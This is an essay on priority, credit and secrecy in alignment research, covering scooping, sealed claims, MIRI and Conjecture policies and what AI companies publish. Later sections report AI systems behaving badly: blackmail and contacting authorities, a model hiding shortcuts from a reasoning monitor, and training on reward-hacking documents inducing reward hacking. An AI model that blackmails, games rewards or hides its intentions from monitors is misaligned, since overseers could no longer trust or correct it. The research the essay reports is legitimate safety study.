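Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 authors in the field, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the database. The respondents also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped.

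This pessimism could be enough to keep a finding secret. Suppose the researcher in the two-stage example would get 56% of the credit for winning a race and 44% for losing one. With stages worth 1 and 3, waiting is worth about 2.1 (0.7 × 0.56 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.44 × 4), while publishing is still worth 2.5. The researcher would therefore get more credit by publishing, but would wait if they believed that the winner takes everything.

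The numbers may not carry over to alignment. A protein has one right structure, so two papers about it are close substitutes, whereas two alignment papers rarely overlap that closely. But a second paper with the same theoretical idea adds very little, while a second experiment at least confirms the first. The main results also leave out teams that gave up when somebody else published.

Surveys suggest that scientists withhold data partly because they worry about credit. In a 2000 survey cited in *Codifying Collegiality*, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data in some form during the previous three years. Protecting a scientific lead was an important reason.

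Another way to measure withholding is to ask scientists for their data. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* describes an experiment in which 54% of scientists who had published in leading journals replied to an emailed request. In two earlier studies, authors ignored 49% and 86% of such requests. A reply does not always include the data, and some scientists may have had innocent reasons for not replying. Some recipients later said the email's vague wording had made them hesitate.

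Data can remain unavailable even after a paper is published. *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* found that in several disciplines, including psychology and forestry, critical data were unavailable for more than half of the papers that *Nature* and *Science* had published over a decade. Teams with large DNA datasets may publish from them for many years, so releasing all the data with the first paper would help rivals write the later ones.

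A funder can reduce this conflict by separating access to data from the right to publish on it. The US National Institutes of Health required some geneticists to deposit their data for others to use, but allowed only them and their collaborators to publish papers based on it for 12 months. In a 2013 survey, *Codifying Collegiality* found that 96% of the geneticists who had to deposit data had done so, and 77% of those submitted a first paper within the year. Both percentages are rough because they are based on fewer than 100 respondents.

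### Dating a claim without revealing it

Scientists cared about priority before they had a norm of sharing. Heesen dates that norm to around 1665, when the first scientific journals appeared. In 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as a "triple star" and announced it as an anagram, a jumble of letters that he could later rearrange into a Latin sentence. This established his claim without helping his rivals. Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and wrongly concluded that Galileo had discovered two moons of Mars.

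Academies later offered a more orderly version, in which a scientist could deposit a sealed note and the academy would record the date and keep the note closed. Antoine Lavoisier left one with the French Academy of Sciences in November 1772, reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the academy a sealed note in 1940 and died a few months later. The academy opened it in 2000 and found results about random processes that other mathematicians had since discovered independently.

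The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a code that a computer calculates from a file and that a seller can publish before approaching a buyer. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. A researcher posts the code somewhere public that records the date. If the claim is short, the researcher should first add random characters to the file, because otherwise a rival could guess likely sentences and test each one against the code.

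A sealed claim proves less than it seems to, because its author may have sealed several incompatible guesses and revealed only the right one. Sealed claims could also reduce sharing. The table shows what would happen in the two-stage example if the field gave them full credit.

| Credit for stages one and two | Publish stage one | Keep quiet | Keep quiet with a sealed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
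| 2 and 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The sealed claim protects the credit for stage one, and the researcher keeps a 70% chance of winning stage two, so even the researcher who would otherwise have published prefers to wait. A field could prevent this by honouring a sealed claim only if its author publishes within a few months.

Hashes are more useful before a private conversation. A researcher who posts one before explaining the idea to a possible collaborator or trying to sell it to a company can later show what they already knew.

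Scientists who post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, put a date on their idea and share it at the same time. Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, which a preprint can provide, and validation, in which other scientists judge the work. The risk of posting a preprint seems small. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by the biology preprint server bioRxiv, in which about 2% of respondents said that posting one had lost them a claim to priority or their choice of journal.

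### Credit for alignment research

Many alignment ideas first appear in forum posts or conversations. A forum post works much like a preprint, since it has a public date and anyone can use it. It can also be very short. Boyer predicts that scientists would publish results half the usual size if a journal accepted them, and forums have probably had a similar effect on alignment research. However, a university hiring committee may give little credit for a post that impresses other alignment researchers.

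Conversations leave no record, so a researcher who describes an idea over lunch depends on the other person's memory and honesty for credit. This matters less when it is easy to tell who contributed what. Marie Thursby, quoted by Georgia Tech, suggests that mathematicians and computer scientists sometimes share unsolved problems to attract others to their field, perhaps because their results come in separate pieces. An alignment experiment with its own code and data may be separable in the same way, but a new way of thinking about deception is harder to trace to one person.

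Credit does little to encourage people to share failures, tools and replications. Heesen's argument covers only results that earn enough credit, and he notes that sharing falls steeply for material too minor or detailed to publish. A team whose training method fails will usually earn more credit by trying another method than by writing up the failure. Replications also earn little credit, although alignment badly needs them because a method that succeeds on one model may do nothing for another. Heesen proposes giving more credit for whatever a field wants its members to share.

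Hidden failures may also delay good projects. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, model two rivals deciding whether to invest in a risky project. If evidence is private, each wonders whether the other has held back because of bad news, so both want more evidence before they invest. An alignment team might likewise hesitate over a promising method because it suspects that a larger company has already tried it and failed.

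Outsiders also worry that experts will ignore their work, or that a well-known laboratory will develop their idea and get the credit. Hill and Stein found some support for the second worry. A high-reputation laboratory that scooped a little-known one received 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known laboratory that scooped a high-reputation one received only 46%.

An outsider who mainly wants credit should still usually publish. Suppose they have a 10% chance of beating a large AI company to stage two, which is worth 3 units. Publishing stage one is then better, by the rule above, if it brings them more than 0.3 units. If stage one ought to earn 1 unit, they could lose more than half of it and still do better than by keeping quiet. Fear of being ignored is an even weaker reason for secrecy, because nobody can give credit for an idea they haven't seen.

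### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents running on its Claude models had found an unknown enzyme system. The system's DNA has repeats resembling those of CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database and that the company does not yet know what the system does.

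Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon questioned the claim. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that Mestre had worked on the system for four years. The Copenhagen team had often used Claude in that work and given it important unpublished findings, which Mestre suspected had helped Anthropic make its discovery. In Hunt's later report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

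Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both sides may be telling the truth. Two groups that search similar DNA data can find the same thing independently, as the races in structural biology show. But outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's assurance. A dated hash or sealed note could have proved that the Copenhagen team had its finding first, but it could not have shown whether Claude used that finding.

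Alignment researchers have even more reason to worry about this kind of overlap. Many of them use commercial AI models to write code and discuss ideas, and the companies that run those models do alignment research themselves. AI agents also tend to settle on similar ideas, so a company could independently reach the same result as one of its customers and still appear to have stolen it.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the dispute has made researchers more guarded. It easily could, because the scientists in Hill and Stein's survey already overestimated their risk of being scooped by a factor of about nine. Worried researchers might keep unpublished ideas out of commercial chatbots, or use a model that runs on their own computers. Using a local model would do little harm to other people. Talking to fewer colleagues would do more, because safety ideas would spread more slowly.

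Faster rivals are also a reason to publish sooner. A company that can put hundreds of agents on a problem may well work more than twice as fast as a university group. In the two-stage model, a group facing a rival that fast does better to publish stage one, even if that stage earns only a quarter of the credit. If the Copenhagen team had posted a preprint before September 2026, it would have had a public claim to the discovery, whatever Claude found later.

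## Secrecy because a finding is dangerous

Some researchers give up the credit for a finding because they think publishing it would do harm. They worry most about dual-use findings, which help safety but can also help people cause harm or build more capable AI. For example, a better understanding of how models plan might help researchers notice a model planning to deceive its users, but it might also help them build models that plan better.

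In the argument for secrecy, safety is a race against AI companies. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years to learn how to control very capable AI, and companies will build it in eight. A finding that saves the researchers a year and the companies three months cuts the shortfall from 24 months to 15. But if it saves the researchers three months and the companies a year, the shortfall grows to 33 months, even though the finding helps alignment.

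### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, announced in 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and Soares thought it very hard to predict where such insights would lead. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound so that users know how large the error might be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers any faster, so an alignment insight of that kind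 would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. It might take years to find out which kind an insight was, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

His other reasons had less to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he doubted that many outsiders would benefit from them. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to judge whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to a colleague. This was their own impression, but it is plausible. Given these reasons, some of MIRI's work would probably have stayed unpublished even if everyone had agreed it was harmless.

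Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. People elsewhere working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a startup that works on alignment, published its internal secrecy policy so that others could hold it to its promises and improve on the rules. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as a faster way to train AI models, and not information that would merely embarrass the company. Even Conjecture's interest in a known technique can be covered, because revealing it may draw other people's attention to the technique.

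Each project is labelled secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects may be shared with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and one partner organisation. Anyone may know about a public project. A coordinator, initially a senior leader named Connor, knows about every secret and private project. Any employee can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.

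Conjecture keeps the lists short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%.

Conjecture's policy deliberately makes releasing information harder than hiding it. A private project can become public only if everyone on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and its suggestions included the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger. This caution makes sense because nobody can take back a published idea. But Conjecture also accepts that most ideas are useful mainly as input to other people's thinking, and they can't be used that way if hardly anyone hears them.

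### How much should researchers hide?

Soares has applied similar reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He supports this research and doesn't think it is yet close to making AI much more capable. But he expects that if it succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will produce large advances in capability along the way. He argues that researchers should then stop publishing these advances and share them only within a network of people who promise not to use them to build more capable AI.

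One objection to secrecy is that interpretability may progress more through software that thousands of people use, report problems with and improve than through a few great insights. Secrecy would then do far more damage, because tools improve slowly when few people use them. Some critics would accept AI becoming more capable six months sooner if every developer could then look inside their models fairly easily.

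In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further and called on people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argued that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so a useful idea will usually help the builders more. Leake also argued that alignment needs more steps that have to happen in sequence, which makes lost time harder to recover. Under this proposal trusted researchers could still talk privately, although Leake admitted that no good system existed for this.

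Other researchers replied that it is hard to speed up AI development by accident. Companies already have more ideas than they can test, and most of them fail, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work. An outsider who worries about revealing a breakthrough may not know how many people have already tried the same idea.

The small size of the safety field also weakens Leake's case. If ten people work on making AI more capable for every safety researcher, and safety researchers would be equally good at that work, then moving all of them to it would speed it up by only about 10%. Their accidental contributions should be much smaller. If secrecy made safety research half as productive, it would slow that research far more than it slowed companies. This argument fails if a few safety findings are unusually useful for building capable AI, as critics say of one famous method.

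AI agents have made ideas cheaper to test, so a company can now try many more published suggestions than it could in 2024. Publishing an untested idea is therefore riskier. But agents also make others more likely to rediscover an idea, so keeping it secret delays them less than it used to.

### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method as an early step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

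Critics say RLHF turned a clumsy text predictor into a popular product and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Defenders of the research think RLHF gets too much of the blame. ChatGPT was easy to use, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Training a model to imitate good conversations might have worked almost as well, and another company would have tried human feedback sooner or later. They also argue that researchers can learn more about the difficult problems in alignment once they have a basic method that works.

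The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe. The critics seem right that making AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell, and that this can attract money to the whole industry. But that doesn't mean keeping RLHF secret would have helped. If the defenders are right about rediscovery, secrecy would have delayed ChatGPT only briefly, while depriving safety researchers of a method they could study and improve. People still disagree about RLHF's effect years after its release, so a researcher deciding whether to publish a new method should be very unsure of any forecast.

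### When a partial solution looks complete

A safety solution can do harm even if it doesn't make AI more capable. For example, a method might train an AI system toward the right goal but not prevent the system from merely pretending to have that goal. A company that doesn't take deception seriously might treat the method as a complete solution and release a dangerous model sooner.

For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The partial solution cuts it to 7% if companies keep their other precautions, but raises it to 15% if they think the problem is solved and drop them. Publishing then reduces the risk as long as the chance of this misunderstanding is below 37.5%.

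The obvious remedy is to publish the method along with its limitations. This works less well if companies don't believe in the remaining problem, since they may ignore the warning too. However, many companies would probably release their models even without a solution, in which case a partial one is more likely to help than to harm.

If everyone hides partial solutions, somebody has to complete the whole solution without help or outside criticism, which seems very unlikely to succeed. A researcher who is seriously worried about publishing a method could start by showing it to five or twenty people who understand its limitations. They might fill the gap in the method, or at least find a clearer way to explain the gap.

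### Whether warnings can teach AI to misbehave

AI models learn from text on the internet, which includes much writing about AI. A detailed warning that models might sabotage their developers could therefore make future models slightly more likely to do it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues reported experiments at Anthropic that tested whether training a model on writing about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but gave no demonstrations. Documents claiming that Claude often reward hacks made the behavior more common, roughly doubling it in the largest model, while documents claiming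 that Claude doesn't made it less common. Hu and colleagues described the work as preliminary. Their larger collection of documents contained about 112 million words, far more than any group of researchers would write about one danger, and Anthropic's standard later training removed the increase.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained several versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

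| Training data | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents had a small harmful effect that didn't carry over to other scenarios. Random choice would produce the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Producing this small effect took about 2,800 documents for each scenario. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose bad actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

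There are still reasons for concern. Removing ordinary discussion of AI made a larger difference, which suggests that the effects of everything people write about AI may add up. Tice and colleagues also found that some increases in bad behaviour survived the further training when they added the documents late, using about a tenth as many. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the effect on a modern AI agent could be larger or smaller.

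The results give developers a better option than asking researchers to keep quiet. Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it, and no one can write such an example until someone has described the danger.

A few safety solutions may need more care to publish. If a developer catches deception by monitoring a model's written reasoning, a detailed public description of the monitor could help later models work out when they are being monitored. Developers could filter such descriptions out of their training data, and researchers could put the details on pages that require a login. Both options keep the details available to other people, so this risk is usually a reason to publish carefully rather than withhold the method.

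### Secrets that nobody can check

A research group that says its work is too dangerous to publish may be right. It may also have found nothing worth publishing, or be mistaken about what it has found. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and the claim can bring the group money and status in any of these cases. Buyers face the same difficulty under the disclosure paradox, but a buyer who doubts the seller can usually decline to buy, while a donor who declines to fund the group may leave important safety work unfunded.

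#### Life inside a secretive organisation

Secrecy can also hide mistakes from colleagues. Jessica Taylor, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, recalls working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, as it was becoming more secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, in case somebody had to admit to a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also says that people discouraged a blog post estimating when AI would reach human level, because they thought discussing the question would bring AI sooner. That estimate was part of the case for secrecy, so discouraging debate about it made the policy harder to question.

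A reply from MIRI's side, on the page *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, called many of Taylor's claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts. Rules against asking colleagues about their work are normal in military research, but a small alignment group probably loses more by having them because it depends much more on informal criticism.

Former MIRI staff later argued about how anyone could fund such work. One side complained that nobody could check MIRI's research, and that it seemed to outsiders to amount to very little. The other replied that some ideas might be too dangerous to share, and suggested treating researchers with a strong public record somewhat like tenured professors. Donors would support them without seeing their secret work, but nobody would have to accept their opinions because of that work.

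The critics did not object to funding on those terms, but they thought outsiders should assume that any particular secret is almost certainly unimportant, because many AI researchers claim to have one. A researcher could overcome that assumption by demonstrating what the secret makes possible, letting an independent person evaluate it, or publishing other work of similar quality.

#### What donors could see

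Some donors thought that funding people on their word that they were doing good work would invite abuse. They also worried that hiding the best research would make alignment look unproductive and put off newcomers. A more sympathetic view was that little was lost when MIRI stopped explaining its work, because few people had used its earlier public work.

More recently, a critic asked MIRI for a list of its results and spending, including at least the hours spent on its secret projects. A MIRI staff member replied that there was no such list mainly because MIRI wanted to try unusual projects, most of which would probably fail, without having to justify each one. Danger was not the main reason, and MIRI accepted that its approach would suit only some donors. This is a reasonable way to run a research group, but it is an argument for freedom from supervision rather than for secrecy about dangerous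 ideas.

#### How the research turned out

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the main project had "largely failed". The project had tried to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's machine learning. Soares was unsure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. The same member of staff later said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had not succeeded either.

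The project might have failed even without secrecy, since most ambitious research fails and this project was unusually ambitious. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, or they might have misunderstood the work, as Soares said readers of MIRI's earlier papers often had. But because most of the research stayed secret, other people couldn't learn which approaches had failed or try to repair them. A negative result is usually less dangerous than a successful method, so MIRI could probably have published more about what went wrong.

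The announcement also counts against the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to raise money. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had received more than $6 million in donations that year. It reported the failure when it could have hinted at secret progress, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

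In 2023 MIRI shifted its main effort from research to policy and public communication, though it still supported some technical research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. This work depends on persuading strangers, which is very hard when the evidence is kept secret from them.

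### Telling precaution from self-interest

Outsiders can't read a holder's mind, but they can look at how the holder treats the secret. Four signs suggest real concern about harm:

- The holder doesn't profit from keeping the finding secret.
- The holder shows it, free of charge, to somebody competent whom others trust.
- The holder says in advance what would make it safe to release.
- The holder accepts somebody else's verdict on whether to release it.

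Someone who is honestly worried may still fail one of these tests. An unknown researcher might not know a suitable judge, and every extra person who learns a secret may leak it. If each judge has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, showing the finding to two of them creates almost a 10% chance of a leak. For most safety findings, an independent opinion seems worth that risk. A holder who refuses every possible judge is asking others for a great deal of trust.

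The table applies the signs to the two written policies.

| Sign | MIRI | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| No profit from secrecy | Mostly. It sold nothing and expected secrecy to make fundraising harder | Doubtful. A faster way to train models would also help a company compete |
| A trusted judge sees the finding | Not required. MIRI kept open the option of sharing with selected groups | Required before publication |
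| Conditions for release | Vague. It would usually look for a specific safety benefit | Clear about who must agree, less clear about what should persuade them |
| Someone else's verdict counts | No. MIRI decided for itself | Partly. Outsiders can block a release but can't order one |

Conjecture's rules protect better against careless publication than against unnecessary secrecy. The outside judges see a project only after its members have agreed to make it public, so no outsider reviews a decision to keep something hidden. A company that wanted to use safety as an excuse for protecting its lead could follow these rules and never face an objection. Conjecture could fix this by also letting the judges examine a few of its secret projects each year and recommend some for release.

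MIRI had less to gain from its secrets, which makes its stated motives more believable, but its policy relied almost entirely on its own judgement. It could have asked one or two respected outside researchers to read the secret work and tell donors whether it seemed worthwhile. They might not have spotted the flaws in such an unusual project, but they could have confirmed that there was serious work to keep secret.

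Soares's proposed interpretability network does better on two of the signs. Members would show their findings to one another and promise not to use them to build more capable AI, which removes one of the main ways to profit from them. Someone would still have to check that they kept the promise. Leake's proposal has no judge and no conditions for release, so a well-meaning researcher who followed it could hide a valuable safety solution indefinitely.

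## What AI companies publish and what they hold back

AI companies have reasons both to share safety findings and to withhold them, and people who have considered these reasons disagree about which are stronger. Some expect companies to withhold their findings, while others expect them to share freely but do too little safety research.

### Reasons to hoard and reasons to share

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several ways a company could benefit from safety hoarding, or withholding safety research for commercial reasons. Corporate customers want reliable models, so a reputation as the only safe developer is worth money, and a company would lose it by publishing its method. If governments tighten the rules, a company that could comply at once would win customers from rivals that couldn't, which gives it a reason to keep its methods private until then. A company might also hold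 back a breakthrough until the public cares more about safety, when announcing it would do more for the company's image. The essay notes that this last plan is risky, since somebody else may find the result first or newer models may make it useless.

A company may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment. If it published a method that prevents deception but doubles the cost of running its models, and then didn't use it, critics would ask why. Warning about a problem that nobody can fix yet would be awkward for similar reasons. Embarrassment would therefore lead a company to hide expensive methods and unsolved problems, in addition to the cheap, effective methods it would hide because of competition.

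The argument for sharing safety solutions depends on what customers can check. When a model fails at a task, a rival can win the customer by showing that its own model succeeds. But few customers could check that one company's model is less prone to rare misconduct. To be 95% confident that a model blackmails people in fewer than one in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million conversations without a single case. An incident at one company may therefore put customers off AI in general. If so, every company gains by helping its rivals avoid incidents, but each will also tend to spend too little on safety research, because it pays the full cost while the whole industry benefits.

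However, much safety work deals with behaviour that customers notice. A model that refuses harmless requests annoys users, who can compare it with a rival that answers them. Companies can compete on this kind of safety as they do on speed.

A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* argued that customers care whether a model makes mistakes in their own business, but have little reason to care how much their supplier adds to the risk of a catastrophe, which falls on everybody whichever supplier they choose. Even a perfectly altruistic customer, the commenter argued, would have no reason to reward a company for keeping a method against catastrophe to itself. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorised tasks costs that customer money and may also be an early sign of something much worse.

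Tsoy's model of firms that build products on one provider's language model helps show when each argument holds. It covers investment in safety, not publication, and only ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each firm pays for its own accidents, so safety work lowers its costs. A firm's profit rises when its own costs fall and drops when its rivals' costs fall, and the drop is larger when their products are more alike.

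Tsoy's profit formula can also give a rough price for sharing. Suppose two firms each have costs, including accidents, equal to 40% of the highest price any customer would pay, and one finds a safety method that cuts its costs to 38%. The table shows how much its profit grows, leaving aside the provider's fees.

| What the firm does | Products nearly identical | Products very different |
|---|---|---|
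| Keeps the method to itself | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Shares it with the rival | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The firm is better off with the method in every case, but sharing it reduces the gain by almost half if the products are nearly identical and by only about a twentieth if they are very different.

The argument for hoarding is therefore strongest for methods that prevent everyday failures, when companies sell close substitutes, as the leading AI models are for many tasks. The argument for sharing is strongest for methods that prevent rare disasters that would hurt every company, which Tsoy's model leaves out. Many methods reduce both kinds of risk. A method that stops a model from deceiving its users might one day prevent a catastrophe, but the company may well decide whether to publish it based on how it affects this year's sales.

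Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest, which gives some support to the other half of the sharing argument, that companies will invest too little. The provider's customers may together be willing to pay more for extra safety, but each negotiates its own fee separately, so the provider doesn't receive that extra payment.

### What staff and former staff report

Most of what outsiders know about the companies' publishing habits comes from current and former employees. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected several of their accounts in 2025. Some of these employees are anonymous and none gave figures, so their accounts of how much each company withholds are mostly hearsay.

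Current and former OpenAI employees have given different accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as abuse and biological weapons, and that most of this work was never published. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both could be right, because they were describing different kinds of work. But Steven Adler, who has left OpenAI, said he met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao accepted that other colleagues might have had less freedom to publish than he did.

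An anonymous former policy researcher said that getting approval to publish at OpenAI had become harder over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. This fits the embarrassment argument, though it is one person's experience. Another former employee said that the company's now-disbanded Superalignment team could mostly publish what it liked, and that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway. Informal spread may help companies whose staff live in the same city and socialize together, but it probably helps companies in China much less.

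The main source on Google DeepMind is a *Financial Times* article from April 2025, which the essay summarises. The newspaper reported that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad beside theirs. The article is better evidence than an anonymous remark to a blogger because it describes a specific rule. But the rule covers AI research in general, and nobody has reported how many safety papers it delayed.

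Six months is a long time when companies release new models every few months. In the earlier example of delay, a six-month embargo would lose 0.6 percentage points of risk reduction. An embargo is still far better than permanent secrecy, and a company could easily exempt safety papers from it.

The accounts from Anthropic are more favourable, but both come from anonymous people who worked there at the time. In late 2023 a prominent employee said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025 a senior researcher said that people were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Neither account describes hoarding, and they fit the more ordinary explanation that a lot of safety work stays private because nobody has time to write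 it up.

#### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has disclosed far less than any of these. By late July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might soon show its first product.

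SSI did let one outsider, NVIDIA, look at its research. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced in July 2026 that it had invested after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". It described that research as a new direction towards AI that is both powerful and robustly aligned. This is one way around the disclosure paradox, because the buyer inspects the idea before paying and the seller chooses a buyer that profits more from supplying the seller than from copying the idea. A lone researcher with a safety method could rarely arrange this.

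On this evidence, it would be unfair to accuse SSI of hoarding because of its silence. The company may have no finished safety solution, or it may be unable to separate the research that makes its AI safe from the research that makes it powerful, in which case publishing could be dangerous. But NVIDIA is an investor, so its approval is a weak substitute for an independent researcher's opinion. If SSI does have a better way to align AI, every other developer is building its models without it.

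### Embarrassing results that companies did publish

Companies have also published many findings that made them look bad. The best-known example is Claude's blackmail, which Anthropic reported in 2025. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled many news articles vilifying Claude for the blackmail and for contacting the authorities about users it suspected of crimes. The commenter thought it sad that the press had punished the one company open enough to publish such results. Another commenter thought Anthropic had brought some of this on itself by seeming to present the reports to the authorities as a feature, though the company's own document had listed that behaviour among "concerning extremes". Whoever was to blame, other companies could see that publishing these results had led to bad press.

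OpenAI's 2025 study of covert actions reported its weaker result along with the impressive one. In the same year, the company warned that punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Google later penalized a model's reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

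Google's account of what went wrong in one of its training runs is stronger evidence of openness than a report about how a released model behaves, because hardly anyone outside Google could have discovered the problem. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for blackmail, so a company that hides that behavior risks having somebody else announce it.

Many of these disclosures were easier to make than they look. Google used its mistake to explain why it does not penalise a model's reasoning, and OpenAI reported its bad news along with a method that largely worked. Anthropic's July 2026 case studies of sabotage and fraud covered models from several developers, so its rivals shared the embarrassment. This fits the complaint that OpenAI makes it harder to publish a problem without a solution. There are exceptions. Anthropic had no proven fix for blackmail when it first reported it,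 and it later admitted that the best method from its automated researchers had made no significant difference to one of its commercial models.

None of this shows what proportion of their findings the companies publish. A company that released ten awkward results might have had twelve or two hundred. To find out, an independent reviewer would need a list of every safety study the company had finished, including the ones it decided not to release.

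### Crash data from self-driving cars

Companies that make self-driving cars have had longer to decide what to do with safety knowledge. They rarely release their records of crashes and near-crashes, even though each company could use the others' records to improve its own cars.

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why. In 2023 they held 50- to 90-minute video interviews with twelve people who worked on self-driving cars at twelve organisations. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half at specialised technology organisations, and three also had academic affiliations. Two of the researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

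All the interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One described self-driving cars from different companies repeatedly collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. But none reported using outside safety-critical data to design their cars. They used public datasets, if at all, mostly to train staff, compare algorithms or get attention for their work.

Privacy and file size, the usual explanations for secrecy, turned out to be weak, and two other obstacles mattered much more. Privacy was a solvable problem, since most companies already blurred people's faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that it sometimes serves as an excuse. The companies also had ways to cope with huge files.

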